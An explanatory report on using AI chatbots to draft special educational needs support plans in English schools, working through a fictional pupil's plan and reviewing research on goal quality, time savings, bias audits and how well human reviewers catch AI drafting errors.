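> Use the notes below to draft a one-page support plan for Pupil A, who is in Year 5. His class teacher, a teaching assistant and his parents will read it, so use plain English. Use these headings: strengths, needs, target, agreed help, review. Do not add any need, diagnosis or help that is not in the notes. Copy all numbers exactly. If something is missing, write "staff to decide".
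> Notes: Understands and retells stories well when an adult reads them aloud. Strong at maths. Loves football statistics. Reads short words accurately but guesses longer ones from the first few letters. Read an unseen Year 4 passage at 52 correct words a minute in September and a similar one at 60 in January. Will read to one adult but avoids reading to the class. Came to 22 of 30 reading sessions last term. Agreed aim: read long words more accurately, and read faster. Agreed help: a trained teaching assistant will teach him one to one to break up long words, for 20 minutes three times a week. The class teacher will give him texts a day early. Review on 19 March.

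This is the "focus" step of FACTS. The prompt specifies who will read the plan, what to include and what to leave alone. The family and staff have already chosen the help, so the tool only needs to organise it. The notes contain a general aim but no measurable target, so the SENCO uses the last instruction in the first paragraph to have the tool leave a gap for the teacher to fill.

### Correcting the draft

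Tools don't always follow instructions like these. Suppose the draft comes back neatly laid out, with this target:

> Pupil A will become a confident and fluent reader and will read 90 words a minute by the end of term.

"Confident and fluent" is too vague to measure, and the 90 did not come from the notes. Filip gained eight words a minute between September and January, so reaching 90 by March would mean gaining 30 in about half the time. The target also omits long words, which cause most of his trouble. The class teacher doesn't yet know how many he can read, so the teaching assistant gives him a list of 20 unfamiliar words of three syllables, and he reads nine correctly. The teacher then writes:

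> By 19 March, Pupil A will read at least 14 out of 20 unfamiliar three-syllable words correctly (9 in January). He will read an unseen Year 4 passage at 66 correct words a minute (60 in January).

To write it, the teacher had to give Filip a new test and judge how fast he learns. If the SENCO had corrected only the draft's wording, she could have kept the figure of 90.

She and the teacher then compare the rest of the draft with the notes, line by line, and find four more problems:

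| In the draft | What staff do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Attended sessions regularly" | Change to "came to 22 of 30 sessions" | He missed more than a quarter |
| "Regular one-to-one support" | Restore the three 20-minute sessions | The draft lost the detail |
| "Use a coloured overlay" | Delete | Nobody agreed to this |
| "Parents will hear him read in English every night" | Delete | Nobody asked the parents |

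The first two corrections belong to the "analyse" step, in which staff use their own knowledge and trusted sources to check the facts. The other two belong to the check for bias. Plans for pupils with dyslexia often mention coloured overlays, so the tool may suggest one for a child who reads like Filip even though the prompt left out the label. The line about his parents assumes they are free every evening and comfortable reading English. Hedlund suggests asking the tool, after any output, what assumptions it has made. This takes a few seconds and may be useful, but the model generates that answer in the same way as the draft, so staff can't treat it as a complete list.

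Next, the SENCO tailors the plan by reading it from the point of view of the teaching assistant and the parents. She replaces a phrase about "phonological decoding" with "working out long words", and suggests football tables and match reports as reading material. She then moves the text into the school's own record system and adds Filip's name and home language there.

The last FACTS step is to strengthen the prompt. The SENCO adds instructions to leave the target blank and give the parents no tasks, then saves the prompt for reuse, without the notes. The saved prompt contains nothing about Filip, so she can share it with colleagues.

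### Talking to the family and signing off

Filip's parents get the corrected draft a few days before they meet the teacher and SENCO again. They may want it in Polish. The Module 4 presenter advises schools to ask a fluent speaker to check an AI translation where possible, or to translate it back into English with several tools. Translating the plan with AI means entering Filip's information again, so the translation tool needs the same approval as the drafting tool.

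At the meeting, Filip says he hates the sessions because they take him out of art. This explains most of the eight he missed, and it wasn't in anyone's notes. The teacher moves the sessions to the start of the day. His mother mentions that he enjoys reading Polish comics with his grandmother, so the SENCO adds that to his strengths. Staff need to hold this conversation while they are still willing to change the plan, which may be hard when the draft already looks finished.

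The SENCO reminds the parents that she used AI for the first draft, because the Department for Education advises schools to acknowledge when they have used it. If the parents object, the simplest response is to write Filip's future plans without AI. When a school relies on public task as its legal basis for using people's data, they have a legal right to object to that use, and the school would struggle to argue that it has to use AI for a one-page plan.

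The class teacher and the SENCO then approve the final version, and the parents get a copy. The SENCO deletes the notes and the draft from the tool once the school no longer needs them. She keeps a short record of which tool she used, who checked the draft and what they changed. Filip and his parents can ask for the personal data the school holds about him, which could include any prompts and drafts it has kept, and can have mistakes corrected.

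### What schools and trusts already do

Barton Peveril Sixth Form College has gone further than Filip's school. The tool it built for students with access arrangements fills in forms and also picks out the important points from their previous schools' files. Chris Loveday, the vice principal, says in the Department for Education's video that the tool has cut the administrative work by "something like an hour a student". He doesn't explain how the college worked this out, and the figure covers access arrangements, so it is a weak guide to the time a school might save on support plans.

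Staff used to read all the paperwork and judge what was important, and the tool now does part of that job. If it left out a student's need for rest breaks, the form could still look complete, and staff would have to check the file to notice. The college's tool for GCSE results day is easier to check. Students upload a photograph of their results slip, the tool fills in their record, and a member of staff compares the two. Loveday puts the saving from this tool at about 600 hours over two years of enrolment.

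Multi-academy trusts, which each run a group of schools, are also using AI to support staff who work with pupils with SEND, as Tes' *3 ways MATs are using AI to tackle SEND pressures* (2026) reported in October. A trust has some advantages over a small school working alone because, as the data controller for all its schools, it can negotiate one contract and share much of the work on a DPIA between them. At Chiltern Academy, Hannah Guanlao joined a working party to test an AI assistant that the school and its trust had approved. She uses it to tidy her notes from observing new teachers, and says it has saved her hours.

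The other trust examples in the course are mostly about teaching. Matthew Clements, of Leo Academy Trust, uses AI in most of his lessons, often to adapt work for children with slightly different needs, and finds that it makes his administration much quicker. Daniel Davies, of Woodland Academy Trust, describes teachers asking an AI tool to check a lesson plan for anything that might stop pupils from following the lesson. These accounts don't show what most schools do, because the DfE's course features them as examples of good practice and Chiltern's own trust developed the course. But Davies's method would suit a school that is still waiting for its DPO's advice, because teachers can use it without entering anything about a particular child.

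## How good are AI-drafted plans, and how much time do they save?

In small experiments, ChatGPT helped some special education teachers write better targets but made no measurable difference to those written by experienced teachers. Teachers who use AI for plans report saving a lot of time, though most of the figures are their own estimates. There is much less evidence on whether an AI-drafted plan suits the child, and none of the studies below measured whether such plans helped pupils learn more. Most of the research concerns American plans, and the main experiments used models from early 2025 or earlier.

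### The trial behind the guidance

The trial that the DfE's presenter cites was about preparing science lessons. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds education research in England, published the results in December 2024. According to the EEF's *Teachers using ChatGPT alongside a guide to support them to use it*, 259 teachers in 68 secondary schools took part. The researchers randomly allocated 129 of them, in 34 schools, to use ChatGPT with a written guide when preparing Year 7 and 8 science lessons. The rest prepared theirs without generative AI.

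*ChatGPT for lesson planning and preparation*, an evaluation led by the National Foundation for Educational Research, reports that teachers in the ChatGPT group spent an average of 56.2 minutes a week planning and preparing lessons, compared with 81.5 minutes in the other group. That is a saving of 25.3 minutes, or 31%. The evaluators found no evidence that the quality of the lesson resources differed between the groups. The teachers used ChatGPT 3.5, the free model in summer 2024.

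This trial has a strong design and far more teachers than any of the experiments on plans, but a SENCO can learn little from it about support plans. NFER's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* reports that the teachers mostly used ChatGPT for one or two activities in a lesson, such as writing quiz questions or finding new ideas. A science teacher can check a quiz question about photosynthesis at a glance, but a SENCO has to look up Filip's attendance to check a line about how often he came to his reading sessions. If nobody does, a mistake may stay in his file.

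### What does "good" mean for a plan?

Studies of plans measure several different things, and a draft can do well on one and badly on another. For Filip, the pupil in the previous section, they would mean:

| Measure | What it would mean for Filip | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | His parents find the plan clear and easy to read | Mostly teachers' opinions |
| Well-formed targets | The target names a skill, a number, a date and a test | Three small experiments |
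| Fit to the child | The target is realistic for him and the help suits him | Very little |
| Time saved | The SENCO finishes sooner, even after checking the draft | One small experiment and many estimates |
| Progress | He reads long words better by March | One teacher's account of another pupil |

Well-formed targets are the easiest of these to score. *Informing Intervention*, a study of goals for autistic pupils, lists four parts of a high-quality goal: an observable behaviour, the conditions in which the pupil should show it, a level to reach by a certain date, and a way to measure progress. The target Filip's teacher wrote for three-syllable words has all four.

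But the tool's target of 90 words a minute by the end of term, which the teacher rejected, also had most of the four parts. If the tool had added "on an unseen Year 4 passage", a rater who had never met Filip might have given the target full marks, even though it would still have been out of his reach.

Nearly all the direct evidence is about individualized education programs (IEPs), the plans that US schools write for pupils with disabilities. Like a support plan, an IEP sets out a pupil's needs, goals and help, but only the IEP is a legal document. Federal law requires IEPs for more than 8 million pupils, according to NPR's *Overworked and understaffed* (2026).

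An IEP is therefore closer to an EHCP in legal force, and American teachers who draft one with AI have already gone beyond the limit that England's guidance sets for statutory documents. At least one US state, Georgia, takes a view similar to the strict reading of that guidance. *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns* (Blad, 2025) reports that Georgia's January 2025 guidance tells educators not to use AI for "high stakes" purposes such as IEPs.

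### Do teachers write better targets with AI?

Rakap's *Chatting With GPT*, first published in 2023, randomly assigned 22 novice special education teachers to write goals with or without ChatGPT. Each teacher wrote goals for five children with autism. Rakap scored the goals with a standard rating instrument that gives one point for each of ten features. Some features concern measurement, such as whether the goal states how well the child must perform, and others concern usefulness, such as whether the skill would help the child in daily life and in more than one setting.

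The ChatGPT group wrote significantly better goals, whether or not they had prior training in IEPs, and took significantly less time. Their goals also covered the children's strengths and needs more fully. The model can't have been newer than 2023.

A slightly larger trial, Rakap and Balikci's *Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism* (2024), gave a similar result. It randomly assigned 30 teachers of preschool children with autism to the same two conditions. On a scale from zero to ten, the goals of the 15 teachers with ChatGPT scored between 9.1 and 10, and those of the other 15 between 5.5 and 9.2, according to Government Technology's *AI for IEPs*. The trial was published in April 2024, so it used a version of ChatGPT from that spring or earlier.

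The difference is big, but the software may not explain all of it. Both groups received written guidelines on writing specific, measurable goals, but only the ChatGPT group received a handout on using ChatGPT to write them, so the trial tested the software and the handout together. If the handout contained good sample prompts, it may also have reminded teachers what a good goal includes.

Teachers with ChatGPT also wrote a higher proportion of goals about communication, social skills, movement and self-care, while the others wrote more about behaviour and early academic skills. Rakap and Balikci only counted the goals of each kind, and with 30 teachers some of the difference could be chance. But if the difference is real, ChatGPT influenced which goals the teachers chose as well as how they worded them, which goes beyond the administrative support that England's guidance allows.

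Danielle Waterfield of the University of Virginia and Olivia Coleman of the University of Central Florida found no such advantage in the third experiment, published in February 2025. They recruited 56 experienced special education teachers across 22 states. The teachers wrote goals from a pupil's profile, then used ChatGPT to draft goals from the same profile. Raters scored both sets on six dimensions, including clarity and measurability, with no statistically significant difference between them, according to Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs* (2026). Most of the teachers thought the AI goals were as good as a teacher's or better.

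The most likely reason for the different results is experience. A novice may forget to state how well the child must perform or by when. ChatGPT usually includes these details, but an experienced teacher includes them anyway. This is a guess, since the experiments also differed in their pupils, raters and probably versions of ChatGPT. Waterfield and Coleman's design may also have slightly favoured ChatGPT, because the teachers had already thought about the pupil before they wrote a prompt. With a sample of 56, the lack of a significant difference does not rule out a small one in either direction.

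If experience is the reason, a class teacher in an English school who has little SEND training would gain the most from an AI draft but would also be the least able to notice that a target is wrong for the child. Experienced SENCOs could check the draft well, but it would mainly save them time.

All three experiments rated only the goals, which are a small part of an IEP. An IEP can run to 50 pages, according to Government Technology. It also describes the pupil's present level of performance and the teaching and services the school will provide, and a mistake in either could do as much harm as a badly written goal.

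The little evidence on longer drafts is less encouraging. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Pediatric Speech-Language Pathology vignettes* (2025) cites a 2025 evaluation by Kim and colleagues of AI-generated speech therapy plans. The plans' ratings varied considerably, from "Needs Improvement" to "Meets Expectations".

### Do the plans fit the child?

AI-drafted plans are rarely badly written. Casey Celeste, a special education teacher in Waterfield's coaching programme, told Edutopia that ChatGPT usually gives her something "professional and perfectly worded". It is harder to test whether a plan describes the child accurately, and the most direct attempt used imaginary pupils.

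In *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students*, Mian and Obinna (2025) tested two commercial IEP generators, MagicSchool and Playground IEP, at a Georgetown University law lab, using the demonstration versions on the companies' websites. A teacher types in a description of a pupil and gets a full plan within seconds. Playground's public code listed ChatGPT and Llama 2, a model Meta released in July 2023, so at least part of what they tested was already old.

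The law students entered many of their prompts several times and never got the same plan twice. Some differences were substantial. For a ten-year-old Jewish pupil with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, one draft included a quiet space for prayer, while another had no section on religious needs but included a monthly discussion group to explore Jewish traditions. Random variation is harmless if it affects only the phrasing, but here the child's support would have depended on which draft the teacher happened to get. The students also found differences by gender.

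The generators also filled gaps with invented or assumed details. When a prompt left out the school year, Playground's tool put the pupil in fifth grade. MagicSchool's tool described pupils with autism as having sensory problems and trouble with transitions, though the prompts mentioned neither.

Most plans from both products set the success level at 80%, which for Filip would have meant reading 16 words out of 20. His teacher chose 14. That may not be the right target, but she based it on the nine words he could read in January and on how fast she knew he was learning.

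Mian and Obinna conclude that these tools don't produce individualised plans. Their tests support this conclusion for short prompts, like the hurried SENCO's one-line request in the previous section. If a prompt gives only a pupil's age and diagnosis, anything more specific in the plan has to be a guess.

Celeste leaves out the pupil's name but gives ChatGPT everything else she knows, including reading level, recent assessments, interests and frustrations, and then asks for goals. Filip's SENCO did much the same with her half page of notes. Nobody at Georgetown tested this approach, which should give better results because the teacher supplies most of the individual detail.

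Ariana Aboulafia, who leads disability rights work at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, raised a more basic objection. She told NPR that software that works by recognising patterns is, to some degree, "inherently incompatible" with writing a plan that by law must be individual. Her objection is convincing when the model chooses the goals and support. It is weaker when staff and parents have already chosen them and the model arranges their notes under headings, although the model can still add something typical, as it did with Filip's coloured overlay.

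Human-written plans are often not very individual either. Many American teachers use software with drop-down menus of ready-made goals. Coleman, who has been reviewing 1,100 anonymised IEPs from before consumer AI, told Blad that she can often spot a batch by one teacher because the language and objectives repeat. People were criticising IEPs for overusing the 80% figure before AI came along. Stacy Hawthorne, of the Consortium for School Networking, told Government Technology that her son's IEP once had another boy's name in it several times. Her son's teacher was writing plans for more than 35 children and had been copying and pasting.

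The fair comparison for an AI-drafted plan is what a busy teacher would otherwise have written, which may be last year's plan with only the date changed. The best test would take two plans for the same real child, one with an AI first draft and one without, and ask parents and teachers who know the child to judge them without knowing which is which. Waterfield and Coleman's experiment can't replace this test because its teachers worked from a written profile, and nobody can check what a profile leaves out about a child.

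### How much time do teachers save?

Many American teachers now use AI for plans, which suggests that they think it saves them time or effort. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *From Personalized to Programmed* (2025) reports a summer 2025 survey of 806 teachers, 275 of them in special education. Of the special education teachers, 57% had used AI in the previous school year to help with an IEP or a Section 504 plan (another American plan for pupils with disabilities), up from 39% the year before. The margin of error for a group of 275 is about six percentage points, so the 18-point rise is probably real.

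In the same survey, 15% said they had used AI to write such plans in full, up from 8%, and 28% had used it to help choose accommodations. Choosing accommodations is similar to the decisions on provision that England's guidance leaves to people. The survey covers whatever tools teachers were using in 2024 and 2025, and it can't show how good the plans were or how long they took to write.

The time estimates for plans vary widely:

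- Celeste used to need four to six hours for a solid IEP and says AI has cut that by more than half.
- Mary Acebu, who teaches at a middle school in California, used to spend about 45 minutes on three or four goals for one pupil. She told NPR that AI has helped her stop arriving at 6:30 in the morning and taking paperwork home.
- Peetz Stephens (2026), in *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time*, reports a saving of half across a school district.

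These are all success stories, and teachers who tried AI and gave up are less likely to appear in the press. The district result is more useful than one teacher's estimate because it covers more staff, but a district that makes the news for halving its paperwork is probably not typical. Rakap's experiment with novices is better evidence that AI saves time, though it had only 22 participants and covered only goals.

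The largest claimed saving comes from Northern Ireland, where the Education Authority ran two pilot projects, one with Microsoft's Copilot and one with Google's Gemini. *Supporting learners who have special educational needs* (Anderson, Passey and Taggart) reports that the 194 participants saved an average of 10 to 12 hours a week each, more than 20 times the weekly saving in the EEF trial. The two figures measure different things, since the EEF counted only science preparation for two year groups and the pilots covered every part of a teacher's job. Even so, an average of 10 hours is hard to believe, especially because the pilots, unlike the EEF trial, had no comparison group.

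The Northern Ireland pilots are more useful for showing how teachers used the tools, which were versions from 2025 or earlier. Staff used Copilot to condense reports from several agencies into bullet points for subject teachers, and to reword individual education plans more clearly. Others dictated notes during meetings about a pupil's needs and had Gemini organise them into an action plan. In the evaluation of the Copilot pilot, nine in ten respondents rated its effect on special needs work as beneficial or highly beneficial. Only 3.2% of them worked in special schools, so the result mostly reflects the views of mainstream teachers and is fairly well suited to a comparison with English support plans.

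None of these sources says how long an English support plan takes to write. As a rough estimate, Filip's school of 210 pupils would have about 31 on SEN support at the national rate, and three reviews a year for each would produce 93 plans or updates. If AI saved half of Acebu's 45 minutes each time, the school would save about 35 hours a year, or a little under an hour per school week. That would help, but it would not transform a job that most SENCOs in the National Education Union's survey called unmanageable.

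The real figure could be lower, because staff have to check each draft. Acebu says she double-checks everything. Her colleague Paul Stone, who has taught special education at the school for 22 years, called her chatbot "an amazing time-saver" after a few weeks but said he still has to go through it all. For a one-page plan, the SENCO also has to remove identifying details, paste in the notes and move the result into the school's records. If she already has clear notes and the family has agreed on the help, typing the plan herself might take only 15 or 20 minutes. AI should save more time when she starts with a thick file of old reports, as long as she can check the summary against them without rereading everything.

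### Do pupils make more progress?

Supporters expect pupils to benefit from better goals and more time with their teachers. Coleman told NPR that more face-to-face time with a teacher often leads to better outcomes for pupils with disabilities. Acebu gives the example of King, who could not read at the start of seventh grade and now, in eighth grade, reads confidently and goes to maths lessons without extra support. She credits AI with giving her more time to work with him.

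King made progress, but he also had a dedicated teacher, intensive teaching and more than a year to improve. His teacher, Acebu, is her district's teacher of the year and has a doctorate in instructional technology. Nobody can say how King would have done if she had written his IEP without AI.

Saved time and better goals may not lead to better progress. NFER reports that teachers in the EEF trial typically used the time they saved for other planning and teaching tasks or to reduce their overall workload. Shorter hours are good in themselves and may keep good staff in the job, but they don't directly give pupils more teaching. A better goal helps only if someone teaches towards it. Andrea Harkins-Brown of Johns Hopkins University, who is optimistic about AI for IEPs, told Government Technology that there is little sign of special education narrowing the achievement gap for children with disabilities.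 If plans have little effect on teaching now, improving their wording may not make much difference.

Researchers could run a trial in which randomly chosen schools draft support plans with AI, then compare their pupils' progress a year later with that of pupils in other schools. They would need a lot of schools, because drafting a document differently is likely to have a small effect.

### Would today's models do better?

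These studies used old models. The EEF trial used ChatGPT 3.5, and the three experiments on goals used versions from 2023, early 2024 and early 2025 or before. Companies have since released much stronger models. Harkins-Brown planned to repeat Rakap and Balikci's trial in 2025 with teachers of older children with learning disabilities, who would be more like Filip.

Developers have kept working on drafting tools. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (June 2026) describes a system for Taiwan's preschools that turns the transcript of a meeting with parents into a series of goals on the official form. The paper still lists invented content among the main challenges of using generative AI in special education.

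Stronger models can't improve much on the form of a goal, since the teachers in Rakap and Balikci's trial already scored between 9.1 and 10 out of 10. But stronger models will probably follow instructions more reliably. A tool given notes with "22 of 30 sessions" should be less likely to write "attended regularly", and one told to add no new help should be less likely to suggest a coloured overlay. That would shorten the checking and save more time. Stronger models should also be better at summarising long files, the task where a SENCO could save the most time.

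How well plans fit the child will improve less, because it depends heavily on what staff know and write down. Filip missed eight reading sessions because they took him out of art. A stronger model might have helped by flagging the absences and suggesting that someone ask him why, but it could not have supplied the reason, because Filip hadn't told anyone yet.

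## Would a human check catch errors and biased assumptions?

The May 2026 guidance depends on a SENCO checking the AI draft. If she compares it with her own notes, she should catch most made-up facts, but she is more likely to miss omissions. She will rarely notice a biased suggestion, because the bias may show only when someone compares dozens of plans.

### What the reviewer has to find

The AI draft for Filip, the imaginary nine-year-old who reads slowly, had five faults, and his teacher and SENCO found them all. They knew him well and had good notes. Different faults need different kinds of checking:

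| Fault | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A coloured overlay that nobody agreed to | Look for each line of the draft in the notes |
| Omission | "Regular support" in place of three 20-minute sessions | Look for each line of the notes in the draft |
| Generic advice | Easier books for any slow reader | Know the child and the subject |
| Assumption from a label | Ear defenders for any autistic pupil | Ask what the draft would say without the label |

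Most people check a draft by reading it from top to bottom. This works for catching invented facts, because they can consider whether each line is true, but it doesn't prompt them to look for what is missing.

Generic advice is hard to spot because it often suits other pupils. Robbie Torney runs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for children. He told Prothero (2025), in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?*, that an inexperienced teacher might rely too heavily on tools that give struggling readers easier text by default. Easier text sometimes helps, but a child who reads nothing else all year makes no progress towards the level of the class. A suggestion to use easier text would look kind and sensible in Filip's plan, and a busy reviewer could easily approve it.

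### What a label does to a draft

Victoria Hedlund, the AI bias researcher in the Department for Education's videos, describes two kinds of chatbot bias in Module 3. The first appeared when users asked early chatbots to judge between people. The chatbots always put the boy top when told that a boy and a girl had come top and bottom of the class. Hedlund says developers have largely fixed this. She worries more about requests for material for one child, where the teacher gives little more than a name or a label and the model fills the gaps with whatever is statistically typical. A short request for a support plan is this kind of prompt.

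In the Department for Education's Module 4, Hedlund says prompts about autistic pupils, or pupils with ADHD or dyslexia, usually produce "a deficit lens", meaning the output starts from what the child supposedly can't do. An image generator asked for a picture of an autistic child adds ear defenders and shows the child alone. A teacher can see that stereotype at once, but Hedlund says the same assumptions also affect lesson plans and expectations, where they are much less visible.

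In her most specific example, she says that the tool picks social stories for girls and Lego therapy for boys when a teacher gives it an EHCP. A social story is a short text that explains a social situation to a child. In Lego therapy, a small group of children practise working together by each taking a role in building a model. Either could suit a child of either sex, but only Lego therapy involves time with other children.

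These are an expert's observations, and Hedlund doesn't say which tools she used, how many prompts she tried or how often the pattern appeared. Third Space Learning's *Victoria Hedlund* describes her as an educator, researcher and consultant who has written a book on AI bias in education. So she has probably seen far more of this output than most teachers, and she also has a professional interest in the problem. Her examples are a good reason to run a test, but they can't show how common the bias is.

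Two papers on autism support her general point, though neither is about school plans. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) notes that earlier studies found autism stereotypes both in models' internal representations of language and in the autistic characters that models create. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) reports that, in simulated conversations, models treated communication between autistic and non-autistic people as a problem that lies with the autistic person.

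### Tests that change only the name, race or sex

A researcher can test a claim like Hedlund's by giving a tool the same notes twice, with one detail about the child changed. Common Sense Media did this in 2025 with two American tools for writing behaviour plans, one from MagicSchool and one in Google Classroom. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), the testers entered the same description of an aggressive pupil who struggled with reading 100 times. Half the prompts used names that Americans tend to associate with white children, and the other half used names they tend to associate with Black children.

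The plans for the Black-coded names were more punitive overall. Google's tool recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" for Annie and "immediate" responses for Lakeesha. Its plan for Kareem gave no advice on how to respond to aggression. Both companies said they could not reproduce the result, though Google switched off its shortcut for behaviour plans while it tested further. Chalkbeat quotes three plans and gives no counts, so it is hard to judge how large the difference was or how much plans for the same name would have varied.

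A test of IEPs does give counts. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) used the IEP assistant in Khanmigo, a product of the education nonprofit Khan Academy, in July 2024. Every prompt described a pupil in a third-grade maths class who was struggling and was good at sports. Apart from the spacing, which the researchers varied to get different drafts, only the pupil's stated race changed. They coded 69 plans by hand:

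| Help in the plan | Black pupils (25 plans) | Hispanic pupils (23) | White pupils (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-group or one-to-one teaching | 28% | 43% | 81% |
| Tutoring by someone other than the teacher | 4% | 0% | 29% |
| Short-term behaviour goals | 68% | 61% | 24% |
| Timers to keep the pupil on task | 48% | 4% | 10% |

The prompts did not mention bad behaviour. The difference in small-group teaching, the most expensive help on the list, is too large to plausibly be due to chance. But the researchers entered the pupil's race in the box for a disability, which a sensible SENCO would not do, and said almost nothing else about the child. They deliberately chose poor inputs, so the result is a warning about giving short prompts to a 2024 tool.

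The same plans also contained mistakes that any trained reader would notice. Most included training for school staff, which doesn't belong in a child's IEP, and the researchers discarded six others because they covered sixth-grade reading instead of third-grade maths. A reviewer could correct all of these mistakes and still leave the racial difference in place.

The test closest to English paperwork involved adult social care. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used case notes on 617 older people from a London council, with a second version of each in which the person's sex was changed. Four language models then summarised both versions. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 were alike for men and women. Google's Gemma described men's needs more directly and in more detail. One man went into hospital after a fall and was treated for "delirium, a chest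 infection, and Covid 19". Gemma's summary of the same notes about a woman called these "subsequent health complications". Gemma used the word "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men.

Gemma rarely did this by making things up. Rickman checked whether any of 54 medical terms appeared in a summary but not in the original notes, and found only 18 cases across all four models, out of about 1.6 million opportunities. The women's summaries had left information out. A SENCO faces the same risk when she asks a tool to condense a pupil's old reports. If the tool replaces three illnesses with "health complications", the summary is still true, and she would have to reopen the file to learn what the illnesses were.

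Newer models did better in a test of medical decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models, some released this year, written cases of patients in pain. They varied the patients' race and sex, which were either stated or implied by a name. The models rated the pain and made decisions about opioids. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple testing. A less strict analysis of each model separately found six differences, all favouring Black patients.

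This is encouraging, but choosing a rating is a narrower task than writing a page about a child, and a model could choose ratings consistently while its prose still varied. The panel also didn't include the strongest models of late 2026. The earlier audits that Young and Matthews review had conflicting results. In one audit, on emergency triage, swapping the patient's sex changed between 10% and 44% of the answers from five commercial models.

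The medical and care studies both found large differences between models. Gemma and Llama 3 came out in the same year, but only one of them showed bias against women. In the pain study, the share of white male patients who got a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings. So a school can't infer much about its own tool from a test of another one.

### Why each plan can look fine

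Torney told Prothero that he thought the behaviour plans for Black-coded names were "pretty good" when he read them one at a time. He noticed the differences only when he compared the whole set with the plans for white-coded names, a comparison teachers don't make in ordinary work.

A single school's plans would give little evidence that a tool is biased. Suppose a tool reads notes about children who find it hard to join in with others. It suggests Lego therapy for 70% of the boys and 30% of the girls, and social stories for the rest. Filip's school might write six such plans in a year, for four boys and two girls. The chance that all four boys get Lego therapy and both girls get social stories is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. In the other 88% of such schools, at least one child breaks the pattern. Even a SENCO who saw a perfect split could put it down to differences between the children, because each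 suggestion is reasonable.

An audit removes that explanation by using each child twice. Someone takes 40 sets of notes, makes a version of each about a boy and a version about a girl, and runs all 80 through the tool. With the same bias, the results might be:

| Suggestion for the boy | Suggestion for the girl | Sets of notes |
|---|---|---|
| Lego therapy | Lego therapy | 10 |
| Social stories | Social stories | 10 |
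| Lego therapy | Social stories | 18 |
| Social stories | Lego therapy | 2 |

The suggestion changed in 20 of the 40 pairs. If the child's sex made no difference, those 20 should split roughly evenly between the last two rows. A split at least as lopsided as 18 to 2 would happen by chance about once in 2,500 audits.

The published studies suggest several precautions:

- **Repeat some identical prompts.** Models often change their answers for no reason, and the auditor needs to know how often. In the pain study, changing the patient's identity altered the answer only slightly more often than asking again did.
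- **Use several names for each group.** Young and Matthews traced one apparent racial difference to a single name.
- **Check that the swapped notes still make sense.** Rickman dropped records that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence.
- **Test again after any technical change.** One model in the pain study recommended high doses about 25 percentage points more often when a different provider ran it in a different format.

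The person who records the suggestions should also not know which version she is reading. This is too much work for a SENCO, but a trust or a vendor could do it in a few days, using invented notes to avoid data protection problems. The auditor could test diagnoses in the same way, by adding "autistic" to half the notes, but the results would be harder to interpret because a diagnosis carries real information, so a different plan is not always biased.

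Schools can reduce the risk without an audit by leaving out details that the tool doesn't need. Filip's SENCO replaced his name with "Pupil A" but wrote "his" and "him" throughout her prompt, so the tool could still treat him as a boy. She could have written "the pupil" instead.

Reviewers have biases of their own. Research cited in *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) links teachers' lowered expectations to stereotypes about pupils with learning disabilities. Teachers also tend to expect less of poorer pupils and those from ethnic minorities than of other pupils with the same results, according to studies summarised in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026). A teacher who already expects less of a child is unlikely to object when the draft does too. But the second paper notes that models' biases don't simply mirror people's, so a reviewer may notice some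 of them. The tool's bias is also easier to measure, because it can plan for the same child 80 times with no memory of earlier attempts, which a teacher can't do.

### How carefully do people check a draft?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much. With anchoring, people stay too close to the first figure they see, even if they know it is arbitrary. Both could affect a SENCO who opens a finished draft before she has made up her own mind.

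The clearest experiments come from other professions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. By following the wrong suggestions, they made mistakes that they would mostly have avoided alone.

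In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) showed how strong anchoring can be. German legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and rolled a pair of loaded dice before proposing a sentence. Those who rolled a nine proposed about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled a three. A target of 90 words a minute in an AI draft seems far more relevant than a dice roll, so it could well raise a teacher's own estimate.

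A SENCO has some advantages over the radiologists. She has met the child, can ask the class teacher, and can check most lines against written notes. But she has less time than she needs, and although a radiologist may eventually learn of a missed cancer, nobody tells a SENCO that a different plan would have worked better.

The problem is worse for less experienced staff, who gained most from ChatGPT in the experiments on IEP goals. They may struggle to check the kind of draft that Keith Young (2026) calls "polished but wrong" in *AI and Schools*, a talk to Irish deputy principals.

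Even a good reviewer lets some faults through. One who catches nine in ten has a 59% chance of finding all the faults in a draft with five, as Filip's had. If every draft had five, about 38 of the 93 plans and updates that his school might write in a year would keep at least one fault. With a better model that makes one fault per draft, the number falls to about nine. But people tend to relax when a tool is nearly always right. If the reviewer then caught only half the faults, about 46 would keep one, more than with the worse model.

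A trust could therefore measure how many errors its staff catch by planting known ones, including some omissions, in practice drafts. It would learn more about its review process this way than from a signature at the bottom of each plan.

A teacher can also write down the target and the agreed help before anyone opens the tool, so that the draft can't anchor her decisions and any difference stands out. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants Need Better Safety Measures* (2025) suggests choosing tools with some built-in "friction", meaning points where the user has to stop and evaluate the output. A form that won't produce a plan until the teacher has typed in her own target would be a good example. The paper's general advice is stricter than England's. It tells teachers to avoid generating IEPs and behaviour plans with AI at all, because the tools lack the comprehensive information such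 documents need.

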